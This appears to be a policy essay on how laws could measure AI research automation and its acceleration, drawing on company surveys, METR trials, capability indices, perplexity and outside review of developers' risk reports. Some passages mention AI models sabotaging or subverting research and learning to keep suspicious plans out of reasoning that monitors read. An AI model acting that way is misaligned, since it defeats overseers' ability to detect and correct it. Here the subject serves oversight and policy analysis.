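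The rule also needs a spending limit, since a model can often do better with more tokens or more attempts. Legislators could tie it to the cost of human labour, as Anthropic does by setting its limit at five times the cost of its research staff. At that ratio, an agent could spend $20,000 on each attempt at a 40-hour task that costs $4,000 in wages. Twenty such tasks with six attempts each could cost up to $2.4 million per model, which few outside testers could afford without public money or a fee from the developer.

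## Measuring how much AI does inside a company

Measuring how much of a company's research AI does requires the company's own records, because capability tests only show what a model can do. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures that a company could report. They rate each one on how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive it is, meaning how much it might harm the company if others saw it.

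| Type | Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Experiments | Trials comparing people, AI, and people with AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Yearly gains in compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
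| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Surveys | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | Researchers' use of time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects in AI-produced work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operations | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
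| Organisation | Split of compute between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisation | Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | List of actions AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The measures of sabotage detection, misalignment, defects and subversion could support a trigger based on weak oversight, but they don't show how much research AI does. The number of researchers is also a poor measure of that. AI may let a company employ fewer researchers, but until it can do the whole job, it may also make each one more valuable, which would give the company a reason to hire more.

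### Staff surveys

The cheapest method is to ask researchers how much faster they work with AI, or how many hours a week it saves them. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

An earlier Anthropic survey shows how much the choice of average matters. In November 2025, the company reported that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 put their uplift at a median of 2 and a mean of more than 3. A law with a threshold of 3 would therefore be triggered only if it used the mean. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, in a thread that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the figures were inflated. They cover only heavy users, so they can't be compared directly with the later poll.

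The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up comes from a METR trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers submitted 246 tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is poor evidence of AI's effect today, but people may still be bad at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

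The developers took about 1.19 times as long with AI but thought they had taken 0.8 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the fourfold estimate at Anthropic to about 2.7, close to Kwa's 2.5. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the people, tools and work were different. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit lower than its staff's estimate and cites METR's research as a reason.

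Surveys can also overstate AI's contribution by measuring speed instead of value. A researcher might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken five hours by hand. That is 30 times as fast, but the chart may be worth little if the researcher would not have made it without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high. A survey that measures only speed could therefore show an uplift above 2 when the gain in useful work is smaller.

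### Controlled trials

A randomised trial doesn't rely on people's guesses, but it has become harder to run as AI has improved. In August 2025, METR began a larger version of its trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

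METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit of AI, because developers who expected the most from it were less willing to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

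Timing the work also became harder, because some developers switched to an unrelated task while an agent was busy and then found it difficult to report how long either task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), finds speed-ups between 5% and 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. One estimate, deliberately skewed towards high speed-ups to explore the selection problem, is 20%. All are far below a doubling, but they come from open-source programmers using late-2025 models. Reweighting the data also can't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

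The same problem would probably be worse inside a frontier company, where people rely on agents all day and banning the agents would delay valuable work. METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

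This design suits a legal trigger better than the earlier trials because an evaluator can repeat it with each new model and nobody has to give up AI. It compares the new model with an older one rather than with work done without AI, so the result is not uplift as defined here. An evaluator could multiply the results of a series of comparisons to estimate the total gain since some starting model, but the errors would also compound. The pilot covered only one task, and its goal of a shorter running time is unusually easy to score. Choosing what to research is harder to test this way.

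### Code and spending

Companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. At Anthropic, this share rose from low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, puts it at roughly 80% for his company (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*, 2026). Chan and colleagues cite 50% of new code at Google.

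The figures show that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not how much time this saves, since an engineer may spend hours instructing an agent and checking its work. The percentage also can't rise much further, and a rise from 80% to 90% would look small even though it would halve the share of code that people write.

Code per person has no such ceiling, but its measured increase depends on the baseline. Kwa says Anthropic's eightfold rise is relative to 2021–2024, while The Next Web says it is relative to 2024 alone. If engineers were already producing more code each year, the same output would be a larger multiple of the four-year average than of the 2024 figure. A rise in code also overstates the rise in research, as Kwa's estimates show. Anthropic thinks Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, so a line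 of code did not have the same value throughout.

Outsiders can analyse public code without a company's help. Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had AI systems estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated time exceeded 24 hours for 8% of the contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The same problem applies to an example from Anthropic, where Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic might never have spent that much of an engineer's time on them.

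Spending on agents covers work other than coding. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents was worth more than $600 a day at list prices in mid-August 2026, and OpenAI put it at $2,400 a day in its November report. At the November rate, a researcher's use would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits a trend to the company's data and finds about the same rate of growth.

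This is strong evidence that researchers are handing agents much more work, but it doesn't show how much of that work is useful. OpenAI makes the models itself, so list prices may be well above its costs. If it halved its prices, the measured use would halve without any change in the research. The median also doesn't show how widely use varies between researchers. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day, over ten times the median.

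A legal definition would also have to specify who counts as a researcher. OpenAI includes everyone in its research organisation, some of whom manage projects or build infrastructure. If another company counted only scientists, its median could differ even if its researchers worked the same way.

### Researchers' time and important decisions

Chan and colleagues suggest using software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen and adds up the time spent on each activity. A shift from writing code to instructing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and it could invade employees' privacy. A company could reduce the privacy problem by reporting only averages for each activity.

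Data on how researchers spend their time would also help predict how much further uplift could rise. Kwa's calculations from the eightfold rise in code give an uplift close to 3 under two different sets of assumptions. In one, researchers now spend 17% of their time on coding, and uplift can never exceed 4, however fast coding becomes. In the other, they spend 95% of their time on coding, and uplift has no limit. A time survey could distinguish these cases, which a spending figure can't do.

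Code and spending give little evidence of who is in charge of the research, so Chan and colleagues propose surveying how AI influences major decisions, such as starting a training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. Staff would record whether AI drew up the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. A company could add these questions to the forms it already uses to approve large training runs.

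The survey answers would show whether people were still directing the research, which may matter more for safety than how much code they write. But it is hard to judge how much an AI's recommendation influenced a decision, and researchers may not want to admit that they followed a machine's advice. The answers also wouldn't show whether the decisions were good.

### The capital share

The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on compute:

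$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for research}}{\text{total research spending}} \times 100$$

Total spending includes wages, compute and other costs. If AI replaces researchers, the company spends less on wages and more on the compute that runs agents, so the capital share rises.

The table shows how this might work at an invented company that spends $5 billion a year on research. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The last column is a narrower measure, agent costs as a percentage of agent costs plus wages.

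| Case | Wages | Compute for training and experiments | Compute for agents | Other costs | Capital share | Agents' share of agents plus wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 70% | 9% |
| Agents replace half the staff | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% | 55% |
| Agents replace all the staff | 0 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Larger training runs, no new automation | 1.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% | 9% |
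| Many more agents and half as many staff again | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 70% | 46% |

The capital share starts high because training is expensive, so even replacing every researcher raises it only from 70% to 90%. Larger training runs raise it to 80% without any new automation, the same level it reaches when the company replaces half the staff. In the last row, the company uses 13 times as many agents but also hires more people, so the capital share doesn't change.

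The narrower measure separates these cases much better. It requires the company to break down its compute use into training, experiments and agents, a breakdown that Chan and colleagues list as a separate measure. OpenAI already compares its researchers' agent use with the cost of human labour, so at least one company can collect the figures. However, the narrower measure depends on prices. If agents cost half as much, replacing half the staff would give a result of 38% instead of 55%.

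### What a regulator could collect

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, and they name four candidates: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the split of compute and the capital share. They suggest that governments might collect these as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets and could inform lawmakers, but a duty that applies to one company has to be based on that company's own figures. With only a handful of frontier companies, each could also subtract its own figures from the total and learn a good deal about its rivals.

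The split of compute is probably the best of the four measures for a legal threshold. Companies track compute closely because it is expensive and they have to plan large training runs months ahead. A law could require them to report how much compute runs agents for their own research, as a share of all research compute and relative to the compute that serves customers. The comparison with customer compute would help separate automation from general growth. The law would need a rule for classifying reinforcement learning, which uses compute in much the same way as running a research agent. Otherwise, two companies could classify identical work differently.

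The capital share is easier to define, because companies already report research spending for tax purposes, but the invented company shows why it shouldn't trigger a duty on its own. Subversion incidents are worth reporting, but a threshold based on their number would penalise companies that monitor their agents well, because those companies would find more incidents.

For high-stakes decisions, a regulator would do better to ask companies for facts than for ratings of how important AI was. A law could list the decisions it covers and require companies to report whether a person reviewed the AI's recommendation and what they changed. It could also require a list of the actions that agents may take without approval. Chan and colleagues don't include this list among their four candidates, but it would be easy to turn into a threshold, because a company either lets agents start a large training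 run on their own or doesn't. Inspectors would have to compare the list with the company's logs, since managers may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them.

Surveys are too subjective to trigger a costly duty. They are still worth running, because a company can break down the answers by team to see whether AI helps its safety researchers as much as it helps other staff. Trials are more objective, but a regulator would probably have to pay an independent evaluator to run them. For now, one pilot on one task is not much to base a duty on.

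California already requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of internal risks. The legislature could require each summary to include agents' running time per hour of staff time, the compute they used, and the actions they may take without approval. In mid-August, OpenAI would have reported 3.1 hours of agent running time per hour of staff time. Collecting both running time and compute would help, because a faster model can do the same work in fewer hours and a more efficient one can do it with less compute. Some of these figures may need less confidentiality than companies would claim. OpenAI has voluntarily published its running time and spending, and it wants a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI.

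Choosing the level that triggers a duty would be harder than collecting the figures. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last task that only people can do, such as setting the overall direction, could speed up progress dramatically but hardly change the spending or compute figures. A law could cover this case with a separate trigger for any company that lets agents choose and launch large experiments without a person's approval, even if the agents themselves use little compute.

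## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

A speed-up should make a company's models improve faster, even if it hardly changes the company's spending. Attempts to measure the pace of improvement in 2026 gave very different results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. As of August, Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up. According to a measure OpenAI published in November, one part of its own progress had become about seven times as fast.

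### How a capability index works

A single benchmark cannot show whether AI progress has sped up, because scores rise slowly while the test is far too hard, rise quickly for a while, and level off once models can do nearly all of it. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score so researchers can compare models over several years. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks according to Todd's essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026).

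Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a smaller index of maths tests, and the main index works in much the same way. The chance that a model answers a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Software searches for the values that best fit all the results. Models can take different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap enough to link the models.

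Suppose three successive models have abilities of 0, 2 and 4 on the index, so that each improves on the last by the same amount, and they take two tests, both with a = 1. On the easy test (b = 0) they score 50%, 88% and 98%, so progress seems to slow down. On the hard test (b = 4) they score 2%, 12% and 50%, so progress seems to speed up.

Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't necessarily 15% more capable than one that scores 130. The choice of anchors doesn't affect the ratio of two growth rates, but using that ratio to measure a speed-up assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which nobody can check directly.

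### How the baseline and the models change the answer

The acceleration factor is the ratio of two slopes:

$$\text{acceleration factor} = \frac{\text{index points per year, recent period}}{\text{index points per year, baseline period}}$$

In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.3 in April 2024, a rise of 4.2 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November 2025, a rise of 16.6 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo. Progress was therefore about 4 times as fast in the second period (16.6 ÷ 4.2).

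If the baseline starts seven weeks earlier, with OpenAI's InstructGPT, the factor falls to 1.6. The later period can also end with a different model, such as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The table gives all four combinations, each split at April 2024.

| First model | Last model | Baseline slope | Recent slope | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (January 2022) | GPT-5.2 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 1.4 |
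| InstructGPT (January 2022) | Gemini 3 Pro | 10.3 | 16.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 14.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.2 | 16.6 | 4.0 |

A line through two models exaggerates the problem, because each score is uncertain. The confidence interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, which is wider than the gap between the scores of the two possible first models. Researchers fit lines through many models instead. In Epoch AI's fit, the best score rose about 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before.

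The factor also depends on where the faster trend is assumed to begin. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated that the factor for its own models was 1.86 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. The second figure is so high because it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came out two months after Opus 4.6.

To choose between such fits, Epoch AI's April study tested how well eight kinds of curve, fitted to the early part of the data, predicted the rest. On three of four measures, progress had sped up, and the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so the study couldn't give a precise rate.

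The fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train on them. A legal test that used only those three could detect a speed-up that hadn't reached other kinds of work.

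### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks. METR used it for the assessment it published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025, against March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
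| Same comparison with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-defined tasks | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The first estimate implies that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. Its interval covers only the statistical noise in one analysis, which is why the range across other reasonable analyses reaches lower. A court that looked only at the interval would conclude that progress had clearly sped up, even though the second row leaves open the possibility that the pace hardly changed.

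METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or rivals may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, which would make their scores the misleading ones. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

Counting unreleased models also changes the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a person could still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The safety document for one of Anthropic's Haiku models contained an estimate of about 1.7, and including newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

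A single jump can look like a lasting speed-up if the measurement period is short. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds 8 points at once. The index rises 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the normal amount. Over two years it rises 38 points instead of 30, or about 1.3 times the normal amount. If the index had instead started rising 23 points every year, the ratio would have stayed at about 1.5.

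METR's data are inconsistent with a jump alone, but there may have been both a jump and a lasting speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. If that is what happened, the lasting speed-up is well short of a doubling.

A rule that used the AECI alone and required a central estimate of at least 2 would not have applied in November 2026, because the estimate was 1.9. METR's overall judgement of "about 2" would probably have met that threshold, but it draws on more than the index, including evidence that Anthropic redacted. A legislator would therefore have to specify whether the evaluator should report a figure calculated from the index or an overall judgement.

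Some specialists had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR says its estimate could be too high if progress in the baseline period was unusually slow, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less reliable. The figures also cover only well-defined tasks, and Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete grew far more slowly between June and October than projected from capability indices.

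### Why Epoch AI found no recent speed-up

Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up in 2024 and then stayed near the new, faster trend. As of August 2026, it had found no more recent speed-up. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so METR was also asking whether progress had sped up again.

Part of the disagreement comes from which models each organisation could test. Epoch AI ran its own benchmarks on the models it could access from many companies. METR studied one company, saw data on unreleased models, and had two more months of results. When METR included other developers, its estimate fell much of the way towards Epoch AI's.

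The two indexes also use different benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long tasks for agents, while Epoch AI's depends more on difficult mathematics at the top of the scale. In spring, Anthropic's index put Mythos Preview about six months of progress ahead of a model released two months earlier. Outsiders who converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale found it roughly on trend. Todd thinks Anthropic's index is the better guide to research automation, because an AI system needs programming skills more than mathematical ones to speed up its own development. That seems right, but a company's private benchmarks are harder for others to check.

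Todd had also heard that Anthropic used the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an anchor, which made its scores too high. Such an error would affect comparisons between Anthropic's scores and Epoch AI's, but not METR's factor of 1.9, which compares two slopes on the same scale.

The most recent evidence on public models is METR's November update, in which Kinniment and colleagues conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is about 1.9 times as fast as the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to early 2025, but no faster than METR's earlier estimates of 89 to 109 days for the period since 2024. The tasks changed between the estimates, so neither comparison is exact.

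Both organisations could therefore be right, because Anthropic may have sped up a great deal while the public frontier sped up little or not at all. A law would then give opposite results depending on whether it measured each company's pace or the whole industry's.

### What caused Anthropic's speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in late 2026, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably mattered more a year earlier.

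METR had interviews and data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and algorithmic progress. Bot Mutiny reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. That leaves better algorithms, data and training methods as the likely source, and AI had plainly begun to do much of the work that produces them. This is only partial evidence that AI caused the speed-up, because other things could also have made researchers more productive. Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for attributing 80% of the speed-up to AI, so nobody outside can check that figure.

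Any acceleration came mostly from AI helping people. METR found that models could not yet, on their own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". A rule that applied only once AI worked without people would have missed most of that acceleration.

Compute for testing ideas remains a possible explanation. Tadepalli's calculation, which puts AI's direct share below half, assumes extra compute of this kind. The calculation is consistent with METR's finding, which concerns the compute used to train models.

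Hiring could also speed up research, but it explains an acceleration only if the staff grew faster than before, because the baseline already includes growth at the old rate. Anthropic has not published a breakdown that separates the effect of new staff from that of AI.

One unusually large model could also explain the speed-up. Todd noted in spring that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can make such a leap once by using its compute early, but it can't keep doing so. Todd also thought that Anthropic might be catching up after lagging on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic said in April that the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview came from human research, not AI assistance, and that it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered more at the start.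 The later internal models are better evidence of AI's contribution.

Finally, Anthropic might have trained its newer models more heavily on tasks like those in its benchmarks. Part of the rise would then not reflect greater general ability, and the index would rise faster than the models' usefulness. METR says Anthropic may tune its models less than its rivals do, which is some evidence against this, but that is only one of METR's two interpretations of the data.

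### Why an uncertain cause matters to a rule

A rule that ignores the cause of a speed-up can apply without AI research automation. Epoch AI's index rose about 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before, almost exactly METR's figure for Anthropic, but AI systems did little AI research then. A rule with a threshold of 1.9 and no requirement about the cause would have applied because companies had learned to build reasoning models.

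Whether that would have been a mistake depends on the purpose of the rule. If the rule is meant to give safety research and public institutions time to keep up, the cause of the speed-up hardly matters, because they fall behind either way. The cause matters a great deal if the rule is meant to detect a feedback loop in which better AI builds still better AI. A one-off invention can raise the pace temporarily, but a speed-up that comes from AI may grow as the AI improves.

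A rule that does require AI to be a cause of the speedup has to state how large AI's share must be and how sure the evaluator must be of it. A threshold of "more than half" would be met by METR's guess of 80% but not by Tadepalli's calculation, though METR and Tadepalli agree about how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic's own policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the speedup, and both analyses would meet that standard.

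Even so, doubt about the cause of the speedup can matter under Anthropic's rule, because the cause affects the rule's baseline. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed its threshold, because progress is about twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. But the policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI, which by METR's figures means 2.4 times the old pace. On this reading of the policy, the threshold rises as AI's share of the added speed falls, and it would be 3 times the old pace if AI supplied only half.

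A simpler design would measure speed against one fixed historical baseline and treat the cause of any speedup as a separate question with a low standard of proof. Measuring speed would then not require estimating how fast progress would have been without AI.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, based on how well models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of an AI model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. He therefore recommends that companies compare how well their models predict text and use the results in shared safety standards.

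This prediction happens in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. At each point the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much the real text surprises it:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, N is the number of tokens, and L is the loss, or log-perplexity. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time.

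OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same private sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models as a whole are improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from reasoning models. The baseline is therefore almost flat, so a small change in it would greatly alter the factor. If log-perplexity had fallen by 0.044 a year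 instead of 0.022, the factor would be 3.5.

The sample of text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. He also objects that recent models train on more code, which might improve their scores on a code sample without making them better in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that results for 19 openly available models changed little between code and web text. This eases the concern about code, but the finding may not hold for OpenAI's own models.

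Comparing losses across companies is harder still, because models divide text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has more to predict in each one. If two models each have a total loss of 50 on a 100-character passage, the one that divides it into 25 tokens has a loss of 2 per token, and the one that divides it into 20 has a loss of 2.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.5 for both. Companies would also need a shared sample of text that none of them had used in training.

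For a legal rule, perplexity still has an advantage over training compute, because it also reflects gains from better algorithms. A company can measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone has used the model for research.

### Kaplan's objections

On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's loss curve. OpenAI proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

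The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. In Ivanov's data, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year among open reasoning models with equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. This suggests that about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would have continued if perplexity had stayed fixed. Ivanov doubts that this estimate applies directly to the frontier companies.

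Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text that contains a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

The third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Ivanov's estimate comes from a period with no such limit, so progress at a fixed perplexity could be faster once companies had a reason to focus on it.

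This last objection is weaker against a rule that uses perplexity only as a warning, since a light reporting duty gives a company less reason to change how it trains. The first objection still applies, because Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024, while OpenAI's perplexity trend hardly moved until February 2026. A rule based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed the whole rise of reasoning models. A regulator could require both measures and compare each company's results with its own past results. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough perplexity data to begin this comparison, though their curves are not yet comparable with each other.

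## Outside verification of developers' figures

Nearly every figure on AI research automation comes from the company it describes. OpenAI counts its own agents' working hours and measures perplexity on its own private code, and Anthropic polls its own staff. If these figures triggered burdensome legal duties, each company would have a reason to keep its reported level of automation low.

### What an outsider has to check

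An outsider has to check that the data are complete, that the method fits the question, and that the conclusion follows from both.

A company can mislead without reporting any false numbers, for example by leaving out its newest internal models. Adding such models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Omissions are the hardest problem to find because the evaluator has never seen what is missing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the company's August 2026 report moderately reassuring, but only on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst.

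Even complete data can measure the wrong thing, for example if a company offers its staff's uplift from AI as evidence of how fast its models improve. When the measure is suitable, a company can still claim more than the results support. For instance, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 neither proves nor rules out a doubling.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged the report's main claims by whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether the reviewers agreed with it. Clear evidence can still be incomplete, so METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company hadn't trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability and that METR knew everything researchers would consider essential. The review concerned sabotage by AI models, but an evaluator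 could use the same kind of list for claims about AI accelerating research.

METR then wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models.

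METR uncovered one mistake by asking a follow-up question. Anthropic had said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep suspicious plans out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. The question led to a correction because Anthropic looked into it honestly. METR acknowledged at the time that it had taken many answers on trust, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

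### The staff survey behind the February 2026 report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had done too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for the tests to rule much out. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

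METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that Anthropic's survey of 16 staff provided little evidence about the risk. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or 1%. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged staff towards reassuring answers.

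Five people initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more sceptical on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But a company that questions only the people who gave less reassuring answers is likely to make its overall result more reassuring.

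One of the five participants never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR treated this as a significant fault. METR published its original review alongside a second version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends the original. Publishing the original is a good practice for a regulator to copy, because otherwise a company can fix its errors during the review and leave no public record of them.

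The argument also had a gap that better survey questions would not have filled. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but progress might still speed up enormously if AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

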